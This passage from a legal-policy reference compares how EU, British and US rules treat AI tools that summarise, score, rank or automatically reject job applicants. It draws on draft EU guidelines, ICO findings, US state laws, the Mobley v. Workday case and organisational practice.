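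The draft classes a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk, even though recruiters are free to override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. Another example is a tool that checks applicants' backgrounds and labels them low, medium or high risk. The process formally includes human review, but employers may push "high risk" applicants down the list or exclude them before anybody reads their file. This tool also profiles applicants, so it could not use the exemption in any case.

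The two laws can therefore apply differently to the same ranking tool. If the company's recruiters read all 9,000 applications and consider each on its merits, the rejections are probably not solely automated, and Article 22 does not prohibit them. The tool is still high-risk under the AI Act, so the employer still has duties under that Act. This is sensible, given how poorly reviewers corrected biased advice in the Wilson and Gaudeul experiments.

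Splitting a tool into parts doesn't exempt it either. Under paragraph 75, several AI systems whose joint output materially influences a decision count as a single system. The Commission extends this to AI agents that act through linked steps. Suppose one agent extracts facts from an application, a second writes a summary and a third uses the summary to propose whom to interview. The first two might qualify for the exemption if the company used them alone, but as part of this chain they don't. A preparatory tool can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not feed into anything that materially influences the assessment of an individual case.

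This could matter a lot for summaries, since a developer may sell summarising and ranking in one product. For asylum, the Commission explicitly says that the exemption does not cover a harmless function within a single assistant that also steers the analysis of eligibility. An employer that wants only exempt summaries would therefore do better to buy a separate summarising tool than a suite whose scores it promises to ignore.

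### Neutral summaries in asylum cases

The draft contains no example of a CV summary. The nearest one comes from asylum, where the European Commission exempts a tool that transcribes or translates interviews or produces "neutral summaries for the file", provided it does not advise on next steps or suggest an outcome. The tool loses the exemption if it goes further in one of three ways:

- It introduces something that the applicant did not say.
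- It assesses her credibility.
- It links her statements to the legal framework that applies to her case.

The last of these is stricter than it may look. In another example, concerning public benefits, the Commission exempts a tool that gives officials references to the relevant law and internal guidelines. This is acceptable because the rules are the same for every applicant. Matching the applicant's statements to the rules is already part of the assessment, even if the tool draws no conclusion.

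Similarly, a tool that compares statements may highlight the exact words that differ between an applicant's earlier and later accounts, but it may not evaluate how significant the differences are or label them as credibility concerns. Either kind of output would show a caseworker that two dates don't match, for example, but an evaluation or label would also interpret the mismatch for her.

These examples are somewhat hard to reconcile with paragraph 108, which covers preparatory tasks in general. There the Commission says that an output meant to inform a human assessment can be preparatory only if it is a general input, such as supplementary information, and not a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. A summary of one woman's asylum interview is neither a general input nor an evaluation. The asylum example indicates that the Commission would allow it, but a strict reader of paragraph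 108 could disagree.

Language models sometimes invent details, so the condition about adding things that the applicant did not say also raises a question about errors. An occasional invention would probably not make an otherwise neutral tool high-risk, because classification depends on what the developer intends. A developer who knows that its tool regularly invents details would find it harder to call its summaries neutral.

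Omissions get less attention in this example, although Rickman found them more common. The draft is stricter about omissions when tools organise documents. A tool that sorts an asylum file into fixed categories is exempt only if it leaves nothing out and does not rank the material by importance. No summary could meet that condition, because every summary leaves something out.

### A CV summary arranged by job criteria

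An earlier section warned about a layout that uses the company's three selection criteria as headings. It is hard to tell whether a tool that uses this layout is still exempt under these rules. For example, the tool might put the applicant's sentence "I planned the rota and trained new volunteers" under "team leadership", with a link to her answer, but give no score, verdict or recommendation.

The tool clearly falls within Annex III because its purpose is to analyse job applications, so the developer has to show that the tool only prepares for the recruiter's assessment. In paragraph 253 of the draft, the European Commission accepts that a tool may be preparatory if it describes applications without giving anything evaluative weight, for example by classifying degrees into standard categories. But it considers a tool high-risk if its analysis may restrict access to a job, and gives the example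 of assessing how well a candidate's experience fits the selection criteria. Analysis that affects who reaches the next stage counts as filtering, whatever the developer calls it. The law firm Cuatrecasas also reads the draft as treating analysis and filtering in such cases as one high-risk continuum.

The developer's best argument is that the tool only sorts text under headings. On this view, "team leadership" is a category like "master's degree", and the recruiter decides how much each sentence matters. This argument would be quite strong if the tool reproduced every sentence of the application and put a sentence under two headings when it fitted both. The tool would then also resemble the exempt CV database.

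Together, the three arguments against the exemption seem stronger to me than the case for it. First, deciding that running a workshop with volunteers belongs under "team leadership" requires a view of what the company means by leadership, while a degree certificate usually states its own category. Second, in the asylum example, the Commission does not allow an exempt summary to link an applicant's statements to the legal conditions for asylum, and selection criteria play much the same role for a job. Third, leaving out whatever does not fit the three headings means judging it less relevant. Paragraph 93 does not allow a narrow procedural tool to sort material into "useful" and "less useful". That passage concerns a different exempt task, but it would be strange if a preparatory tool could do the same sorting silently.

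Profiling is a separate obstacle. According to paragraphs 109 to 112, it has three elements: automated processing, personal data and the aim of evaluating personal aspects of someone. The first two are always present when AI reads a CV. For the third, the Commission requires some prediction, assessment or judgement, and says that simply classifying people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling. Placing people in categories to infer, for example, their ability to do a task does count as profiling.

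Whether the criteria-based summary is profiling may therefore depend on whether it classifies the applicant or her sentence. According to the developer, quoting her sentence under a heading classifies the sentence. But writing "has leadership experience" classifies her by an ability that matters for the job. If the tool leaves the heading empty, it has written nothing about her, yet a recruiter will take the gap to mean that she has never led a team. If a court or regulator regarded that as an evaluation, the tool would lose the exemption even if everything else it did was preparatory.

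In paragraph 254, the Commission says that tools that only present facts may fall outside Annex III, but its example is software that displays an *unaltered* employment history. A summary alters what it presents, so even a tool that summarises without applying criteria has to rely on the exemption.

For the woman with the workshop, the versions of the summary would probably fare like this:

| What the recruiter sees | Likely status under the draft |
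|---|---|
| Her words under "Work and volunteering", following the application form | Exempt, if the tool does nothing else |
| Her words under "team leadership", with no verdict | Doubtful, and more likely high-risk |
| Nothing under "team leadership" | The same, with a stronger case for profiling |
| "Team leadership: limited" or "not met" | High-risk |
| Any of these, with a sentence on how well she fits the job | High-risk |

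The first row follows from the asylum example by analogy. A regulator could decide that recruitment is different, because an asylum official has to decide every case while a recruiter uses summaries to choose whom to drop. But if even the first version were high-risk, developers would have little legal reason to choose it over a ranking. The last row also fits what Nghiem and colleagues found about such sentences.

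The AI Act exemption depends on the tool's intended purpose, so a neutral summary could be exempt even if it omits the workshop and the applicant loses an interview as a result. No choice of headings can remove this limit. Article 22 of the GDPR might help her, but only if a court extended *SCHUFA* from scores to summaries.

### Who decides what the tool is for?

The developer is the first to assess whether its tool is exempt. A developer that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the tool in an EU database. National authorities can check the claim, order corrections and fine a developer that misclassified a tool to avoid the rules.

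A developer's description of its product helps determine whether the product is high-risk, but a disclaimer alone does not exempt it. The European Commission would consider the instructions, contracts, sales material and technical documentation together. If the terms of service exclude hiring decisions but the website shows a recruiter finding the "top 5 candidates", the tool is high-risk. A general-purpose system can also be high-risk if its developer presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

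An employer can also take on the developer's duties by changing what a tool is for. Suppose a company licenses a general chatbot whose developer consistently excludes its use in recruitment, then writes a prompt telling it to read CVs and list the best 300. The company has given the system a high-risk purpose, so the AI Act would treat the company as the provider, the Act's term for whoever is responsible for developing a system or placing it on the market. The change could be as small as one line that a recruiter adds to the prompt of an exempt summarising tool so that each summary ends with "meets the criteria" or "does not meet the criteria". Legally, the company would then be using a different system, even though it had not bought or installed anything new.

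### What applies now, and what could change?

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, but the AI Act's duties for the uses in Annex III do not apply until 2 December 2027. An amending law that came into force in July postponed them from 2 August 2026. The new date is fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, so companies should not count on another extension, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

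A high-risk system already on the market by the start date comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that introduces a ranking tool in early 2027 might therefore use it for years without the AI Act's requirements applying. An update may end this exemption, since replacing the underlying language model could well count as a significant change. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply whether or not they change, and the European Commission gives the deadline as 2 August 2030.

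The guidelines could still change. The Commission was supposed to deliver them by 2 February 2026, as IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* recounts, but published only a draft in May. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The separate AI Act guidelines the Commission published on 12 November cover when people must be told that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content, as Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) explains.

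The draft passages on human involvement, linked modules and filtering still stand, but developers should not treat them as settled. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act. National authorities will probably still use them as a starting point. An example of a CV summary in the final version would be especially useful, because the analysis of the criteria-based summary currently relies on comparing a job application with an asylum claim.

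## Where do British and American rules put the line?

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the European Union, so for several years British employers faced the same restriction on solely automated decisions as employers in the EU. That ended on 5 February 2026, when the relevant parts of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. The United States has no general restriction of this kind, but it has a handful of city, state and federal rules, each with its own wording for how much a tool may influence a decision. Older discrimination law also applies to decisions by both people and software.

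### Britain's right of challenge

The 2025 Act replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the new framework as more permissive and notes that it does not apply retroactively. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. An organisation may now generally make solely automated decisions if it tells people about them, lets them give their view and contest the result, and has a person review the case if they ask.

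In the EU, the company with 10,000 applications would have to argue that it needs an automated first sift. In Britain, it may use a ranking to reject the 8,400 unread applicants if the safeguards are in place, and these could take little time. If 5% of the 8,400 asked for a person to look again, the recruiters would need 70 hours at ten minutes each, whereas reading all 8,400 would take 1,400 hours. The company saves that time because most people won't ask. The woman with the repair workshop will ask only if she knows that a tool ranked her and suspects that it missed something.

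According to a footnote in the ICO's findings, the old restriction now applies only to decisions based partly or entirely on special category data, which includes information about health, ethnic origin and religion. To make such a decision, an organisation still needs one of the same three justifications as in the EU: explicit consent, a contract or a law.

That exception could matter a lot in recruitment, because applicants put sensitive information in free text. If someone explains a two-year gap by mentioning cancer treatment, and a language model ranks applicants using the whole CV, the rank may be based partly on health data that nobody asked for. The company could delete such passages first, but that would leave the gap unexplained. The company also could not easily rely on consent or a contract, because the ICO considers both unlikely to be an appropriate basis for processing applicants'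 information in most recruitment.

### What the ICO found when it asked employers

The ICO published *Recruitment rewired* on 31 March 2026, eight weeks after the law changed, but its evidence predates the change. More than 30 employers talked to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026, voluntarily and not as part of an audit. The ICO concluded that many of them were likely making solely automated decisions, but did not publish a count. Employers that volunteer to discuss their hiring software with a regulator are probably more careful than most, so the problem may be more common elsewhere.

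Some of these employers may have mistaken automated decisions for decision support. As a result, they had not told candidates about the automated decisions or set up the required safeguards. This matters more now that those safeguards are most of the protection the law offers. Many employers did have ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on.

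People in the ICO's survey of public attitudes were generally comfortable with automated filtering of CVs but wary of profiling, such as online behavioural assessments. They seem to have cared more about what the software was judging than about whether it could reject them, which complicates the idea that summarising is acceptable and excluding is not. However, those who accepted CV filtering may have been picturing a simple check, such as whether an applicant has a driving licence.

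### A fit score and a pass mark

The ICO applies its test to two cases in *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*. In the first, a tool gives each candidate a fit score based on a test, a written interview or an AI assessment of the written application.

The tool emails a rejection to everyone below a minimum score, and the ICO counts this as a solely automated decision. The tool then ranks the remaining candidates, and managers interview those at the top. A manager rejects the others by hand without considering every application, and the ICO treats these rejections as solely automated too. It accepts that a person has made the decision only after a face-to-face interview.

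Suppose the example company sets a pass mark that 5,000 of its 9,000 ranked applicants miss, and a machine emails their rejections. The recruiters read the top 600 of the 4,000 who passed and reject the other 3,400 with one click. The ICO would treat all 8,400 unread applicants alike, which is sensible because nobody considered their applications.

If an employer wants its tool to count as decision support, a person must make every decision about whether a candidate advances. The ICO expects that person to meet several conditions:

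- They review the case at a point where they can still affect who is selected or eliminated.
- They have the discretion and authority to change the outcome.
- They have the qualifications and training to disagree with the tool.
- They choose whom to interview when several candidates have similar qualifications and experience, although they may consider the tool's recommendations.
- They do not give the tool's recommendations disproportionate weight, and they can take into account the data and factors behind them.

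To meet the condition about similar candidates properly, a recruiter would have to read a great many files near any cutoff, because many of the 9,000 ranked applicants will share a score. The condition about disproportionate weight is the hardest to check, since the experiments on reviewers found that people copied a biased tool even when they thought poorly of it. The list also doesn't cover how long a review should take, so a trained manager with full authority could formally meet most of the conditions while spending ten seconds on each file.

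The employer must also apply human involvement consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage. Reading the promising applications carefully and glancing at the rest does not count as a review of that stage.

### How far does the static-rule exception go?

The ICO's second case is the yes-or-no "kill question". The ICO does not count an automatic rejection for answering "no" as automated decision-making.

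The ICO gives two reasons that don't quite match. In the use case, it says the tool only takes an action that a person has predetermined in response to a binary outcome. In its findings, it relies on the fact that the software does not evaluate or analyse the candidate. But rejecting everyone below a pass mark of 60 is also a predetermined action with two possible outcomes, and the ICO calls that rejection a solely automated decision. The second reason must therefore be the important one, so the line depends on whether software evaluated the candidate at any point before the rule applied.

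That reading gives fairly clear answers for some rules and not for others:

| Rule | Likely treatment in Britain |
|---|---|
| Reject anyone who answers "no" to "Do you have the right to work in the UK?" | No automated decision |
| Ask for years of experience and reject anyone who enters fewer than three | Probably the same, although the answer isn't yes or no |
| Ask ten yes-or-no questions, give a point for each "yes" and reject anyone below seven | Doubtful, because the points add up to a score |
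| Have a language model work out years of experience from the CV and reject anyone below three | Automated decision |
| Reject anyone whose fit score is below 60 | Automated decision |

Under the exception, an applicant who clicks "no" by mistake has no right under these articles to contest the result or ask for a person to look at it, while someone who fails a fit score does. An employer could therefore avoid the safeguards by replacing a model with a few crude questions. It could even reject people with gaps in employment, the kind of rule that Fuller and colleagues found excludes qualified people, although equality law would still apply. The exception is easiest to defend when the condition is essential, the question is clear and an applicant can correct a wrong answer.

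### Is the British guidance final?

The ICO's detailed guidance on the new law still seems to be a draft. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May, and a June copy of *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026) was still marked as a draft under consultation. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO expected to publish the final text in the summer, but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

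A statutory code of practice will follow, but it is not expected to take effect until 2027. It will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. In November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming. Until the code takes effect, *Recruitment rewired* is the most concrete account of how the ICO would judge a hiring process. It rests on the ICO's established guidance, and a court could disagree with it.

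### Five American thresholds

American rules mostly turn on how much a tool's output influences the decision, and each uses different words:

| Rule | Key words | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making | Hiring and promotion |
| California's privacy regulations | "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making | Significant decisions, including hiring |
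| California's SB 947 | rely "solely" or "primarily" on a system | Disciplining and dismissing employees |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | "materially influence" a consequential decision | Jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits |
| Federal memorandum M-25-21 | "principal basis" for a decision | AI that federal agencies use |

None of these rules generally forbids employers from using software to reject job applicants. They impose duties on employers who use the tools they cover, such as audits, notices or giving applicants a chance to object. Disputes about the wording are therefore usually about whether an employer has those duties.

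### New York City's narrow definition

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers tools that issue a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. An employer that uses one must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance.

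"Substantially assist" could cover almost any useful tool, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed it in its rules. An output counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means, including a person's judgement. The law applies if a fit score counts for 40% of the result and two other criteria for 30% each, but not if all three count equally, even though the score may still settle many close cases.

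The example company's ranking would be covered, because the company considered only the rank for the 8,400 unread applicants. But many employers never write down how much weight each factor gets. A company that tells its recruiters to treat the score as "one factor among several" can decide for itself that the law doesn't apply, and an outsider will find it hard to prove otherwise.

The rules exclude tools that only transcribe or translate text, but they can count an output as "simplified" if it assigns a skill or trait to a candidate. A summary that quotes an applicant's own words is hardly a simplified output, but one that labels her an "experienced leader" probably is. Even then, the law would apply only if that label outweighed everything else.

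In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The potential violations have not been proved, but the audit is good evidence that a law which depends on complaints works badly when applicants don't know that a tool assessed them.

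### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, narrowed the range of technology its regulations cover. Earlier drafts covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, which would have included a score that a recruiter used as a key factor. The final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Businesses must comply with this part of the regulations from 1 January 2027.

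Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. If all three conditions are met, these rules do not cover the tool. Otherwise, a business that uses the tool for a significant decision such as hiring must tell people beforehand, explain how it works if they ask and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

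This is close to the British test and would lead to the same result for the 8,400 unread applicants. It might also cover some uses of summaries. If a recruiter rejects an applicant after reading only a summary, without looking at relevant information in the application, she arguably hasn't met the second element. The business could reply that the summary is the relevant information in a shorter form. That reply is weaker if the summary left out the repair workshop, but the regulator could only argue this if it knew about the omission.

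### When software recommends a dismissal

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, which its supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). That person can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, peer reviews or witness interviews. The employer may not use the output for that decision if the person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

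The Act does not protect job applicants, so an applicant ranked by a model will have less protection than an employee with a poor productivity score. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* contrasts the Act with a bill of the same name that the governor vetoed in 2025, which would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring.

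Two features would still be useful for hiring. First, the Act specifies what happens when the reviewer cannot support the output, while many policies on human oversight only require somebody to review it. Second, once someone has shown that an employer used a system to make such a decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This is fair because the employer has the records.

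But corroboration is a weaker check than a fresh judgement, because someone who looks for evidence to support a recommended dismissal will often find some, particularly in a thick personnel file. The Act also doesn't define "primarily". Its civil penalty of $500 per violation is small for a large employer, although a court may order other remedies.

### Colorado writes summarising into law

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 but never enforced it. National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that the legislature delayed its start, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a narrower replacement.

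Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, puts the line almost exactly where this reference's terminology does. Under the law, using a tool to "summarize, organize, or present information for human review" is not a consequential decision. This exclusion does not apply if the tool also scores, ranks or classifies people, makes a recommendation or prediction about them, or draws any other conclusion that materially influences the result.

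To "materially influence" a decision, an output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying. This is a much lower threshold than New York City's. A score that counts for a third of the result would normally be covered in Colorado, even if two other criteria counted just as much. Careful human review doesn't exempt the tool, because the test is whether the output influences the decision, not whether a person was involved.

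The neutral summary of the workshop owner's application, which quotes her under the form's headings, should fall within the exclusion. A "not met" beside an essential criterion is a classification and should fall outside it. Putting her words under "team leadership" is the difficult case, as it was under the EU's draft guidelines. But Colorado's wording refers more directly to effects, so if an empty heading leads a recruiter to reject her, it could be an inference that influences the outcome.

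The exclusion has the same weakness as the EU's exemption, because a neutral summary that omits the workshop can still keep the applicant from getting an interview. The employer would then owe her no notice or explanation under this law. But the summary must be "for human review", so an employer that feeds summaries into another model cannot use the exclusion.

Colorado treats static rules differently from Britain. Its definition covers technology that uses computation to produce classifications or other information for a decision, even if the technology doesn't evaluate anyone. Narrow procedural tasks are excluded, but it seems that they must neither infer anything about a person nor materially influence the decision. An automatic rejection for answering "no" certainly influences the decision. The 1,000 people removed by the example company's static rule might therefore have rights in Colorado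 that they would lack in Britain, unless the attorney general's rules or a court decision give the exclusion a broader meaning.

When a covered tool materially influences a decision, the employer must notify people beforehand. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The applicant can then ask how to correct factual errors and can request *meaningful human review*. The law defines the reviewer as somebody who:

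- has the authority to approve, change or override the decision;
- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- has training in how to conduct the review;
- does not default to the system's output;
- has enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, inputs and main factors.

The useful phrase "primary evidence", which is missing from the ICO's list, should mean that the reviewer opens the application instead of rereading the summary. But the employer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a company facing hundreds of requests may argue that reviewing them all isn't reasonable. Applicants can correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it.

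The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says the date depends on the attorney general finishing the required rules by then, and formal rulemaking began only in August. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) also warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay the law.

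### The federal government's own AI

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, applies to federal agencies, not private employers. It calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and offer a way to appeal.

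Adding a human reviewer does not remove these duties, because AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. In this respect the memorandum resembles the EU's AI Act more than the GDPR. The phrase "a principal basis" also allows for more than one, so an official who weighs a score alongside an interview may still be using high-impact AI.

The principal-basis test is less clear when applied to summaries. If a benefits officer reads both the summary and the full claim, the claim is the basis for her decision. If she reads only the summary, everything she knows about the claimant comes from the AI's output, so that output seems to be the principal basis. On that reading, the tool's status depends on how officials use it, and an agency could not determine that status when it buys the software.

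### Can the vendor be liable?

None of these rules settles whether a company that sells screening software is responsible for the software's effects on applicants. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, may settle this under much older discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied more than 100 times without success to employers that used Workday's hiring software. One rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning. Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'* repeats his remarks to the Wall Street Journal that this convinced him no human had read his application. The timing suggests automation but doesn't show what kind, because a simple eligibility rule or a scheduled email could have produced it too.

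He sued Workday in February 2023, mainly on the basis of *disparate impact*, which occurs when a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, such as older people, whether or not anyone intended it. American discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday had neither employed him nor refused to employ him. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin nevertheless let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, she found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency.

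The distinction between assisting and deciding is central to that theory, because the more a tool rejects and advances candidates by itself, the easier it is to argue that the employer has delegated the job. Workday's spokesperson told ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". A vendor that sold only neutral summaries could make this defence more easily than one that sold scores, but no court has ruled on a summary-only product.

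In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group. It found that Mobley had substantially alleged a unified policy of using Workday's AI system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". This wording does not distinguish between the four functions, so a ranking that only changes the order of the files could matter as much as an automatic rejection if it harms older applicants.

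In March 2026, the judge allowed applicants to bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Workday had argued that only existing employees could bring such claims. She also let the plaintiffs revise some of their state-law and disability claims, Mealey's reported in *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). On 22 June, she let most of the claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed but dismissed a racial discrimination claim and some claims against Workday as a direct employer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss AI Discrimination Suit in California* (2026).

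The June ruling matters outside California because many of the plaintiffs live and applied for jobs elsewhere. They alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran its screening systems from its Californian headquarters. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* said this was enough for the claims to proceed at such an early stage. The judge also refused to dismiss a claim that the software uses "proxy indicators", such as gaps in employment, that may disadvantage people with disabilities or illnesses. A fixed rule against employment gaps could raise the same problem without any AI.

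The latest ruling appears to be from early July, when the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The court has decided that a vendor can be liable as an agent if the plaintiffs prove their allegations, but not whether Workday is liable or whether its tools discriminated against anyone.

Workday and the applicants are now disputing whether the applicants can sue together. In September, the applicants asked the court to certify nationwide classes, arguing that Workday applied common screening logic across its customers. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a report on a small website that covers such disputes, quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor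 that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also argues that two companies built the three features at issue, that the features use different training data, and that each customer has to switch them on and configure them.

That argument has some force. If one employer used a score to reject people and another ignored it, the software may have harmed only the first employer's applicants. But applicants can't see an employer's settings, and if the judge breaks up the group, each of the 15,000 would have to proceed alone. Few could afford to find out which features had ranked them. Enforcement also depends more on private plaintiffs than before, since President Trump ordered federal agencies in 2025 to stop relying on disparate impact.

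### One summary, one score, two ways to reject

The table applies each test to four outputs: a summary, a score, a ranked list and an automatic rejection. The summary is assumed to be neutral, and a recruiter also opens the application where it matters. The score appears beside an application that the recruiter reads in full. Recruiters stop at number 600 on the ranked list, and the entries for that list cover the people below that point. The automatic rejection applies to anyone who scores below a pass mark. For SB 947, the person is an employee facing dismissal, and for M-25-21, the employer is a federal agency.

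| Test | Summary | Score | Ranked list | Automatic rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: solely automated? | No | No, unless it gets disproportionate weight | Yes | Yes |
| New York City: substantially assists or replaces discretion? | No | Only if it outweighs every other factor or overrules them | Yes | Yes |
| California privacy rules: replaces human decision-making? | No | No, if the recruiter understands it and can depart from it | Yes | Yes |
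| California SB 947: solely or primarily relied on? | Probably not | A person must corroborate it if it is the primary basis | The same, if a person makes the final choice | Prohibited |
| Colorado: materially influences the decision? | No, expressly excluded | Yes, if it affects the outcome | Yes | Yes |
| M-25-21: a principal basis? | Probably not | Depends on its weight | Yes | Yes |
| *Mobley*: could the vendor be the employer's agent? | Untested, and a weak case | Possible | Possible | Strongest case |

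## Where have organisations put the line in practice?

The rules leave organisations plenty of room to choose where to draw the line. Nearly all of those that have published their choice say that people make the decisions, but they differ in how much of the assessment the AI does before a person looks. Its role ranges from shortening a document to flagging applications for rejection.

### Summaries for judges, matched criteria for recruiters

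The courts in England and Wales set some of the strictest limits. The October 2025 edition of the judiciary's guidance on AI for judges lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task, but advises against using AI for legal research or legal analysis. Judges should check that a summary is accurate, and they remain personally responsible for anything produced in their name. The judiciary objects to using AI for legal analysis because it considers the reasoning of public chatbots unconvincing. That objection could no longer apply if the tools improve, but judges would still be responsible for work done with them.

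A judge is also well placed to catch a bad summary, because the opposing parties will raise the points it leaves out, whereas a job applicant rarely has anyone to do this for her.

The University of Michigan's *Resume Screening* gives AI a larger role, intended to help staff cope with high application volumes. AI may summarise CVs, show how an applicant's experience matches the required qualifications, and flag possible gaps or questions for follow-up. Its output is advisory and must never be the basis for selecting or eliminating anyone. Recruiters and hiring managers make those decisions, check the summaries against the original applications and document their own reasons. The university gives no figures on how this has worked.

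Mapping experience to qualifications goes beyond a neutral summary, and under the EU's draft guidelines it would probably make the tool high-risk. It can also undermine Michigan's requirement for a human rationale. Suppose the job requires experience of leading a team, and the tool flags a gap because it doesn't count the repair workshop with four volunteers. A recruiter who rejects the applicant can write "no team leadership" as her reason. The file would then contain the rationale the university requires, even though the tool made the finding behind it.

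Checking the summary against the application should prevent this, but only if recruiters open every file. The university also wants reviewers to focus their time "where it adds the most value", which suggests some applications will get less time.

*Beyond Keyword Matching*, a post by a United Nations University developer who built a screening assistant, uses similar language about human oversight but draws the line in a different place. It suggests that AI can handle "initial filtering" while recruiters review the results and make the final decisions. If recruiters review only the applicants who pass the filter, the AI excludes the rest, which Michigan forbids.

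### Reviews without a score

AAAI-26, a large academic conference on AI, used AI to review papers but not to score them or make recommendations. Submissions had roughly doubled in a year to more than 30,000, and the organisers wanted to find out whether AI could produce useful reviews on that scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review listing the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Every paper still had at least two human reviews at that stage, and the AI replaced no human reviewer. The AI reviews took less than a day to generate and cost under a dollar per paper.

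A review that lists weaknesses in detail is an evaluation even if it leaves out the score, and a reader can usually guess what the score would have been.

Senior committee members and area chairs could also use the AI reviews to help decide which papers to eliminate before the conference's second phase. Authors whose papers went on could respond to the AI review, but those rejected in the first phase received the reviews together with the decision. A mistake in an AI review could therefore have counted against a paper before its authors could correct it.

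The organisers surveyed authors and committee members, and 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, while 20% did not. Respondents rated the AI reviews better than human reviews at spotting technical errors, but more likely to contain such errors and to exaggerate minor issues. About half of the committee members who responded thought the AI had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught.

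Only 14% of the committee members said that an AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper. The survey is weak evidence of how the reviews affected eliminations, because it was voluntary and relied on self-reports. Also, of the 1,434 responses from committee members about AI reviews, only 129 came from the senior members and area chairs who helped decide which papers went on.

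### A ranking that people see late

Stanford Impact Labs, a funding programme at Stanford University, let its AI rank every proposal. It receives just over 70 letters of interest a year and shortlists about 15. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system in which several AI agents analysed each proposal and another made more than a thousand comparisons between pairs of proposals. The system used the results to calculate a full ranking with the Elo method, which is used to rate chess players, and explained each comparison. This took two days and cost about $200, whereas the usual first review costs about $3,000.

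People still review every proposal and make the decisions, and applicants can opt out of the AI analysis. In the 2025–26 funding round, the programme first ran its usual review, then showed the AI reports to key decision-makers before they settled the shortlist. The decision-makers had therefore formed a view before they saw the reports, an order that earlier experiments on human oversight gave some reason to prefer. According to the programme, the reports mostly confirmed its assessments but informed some decisions on borderline proposals.

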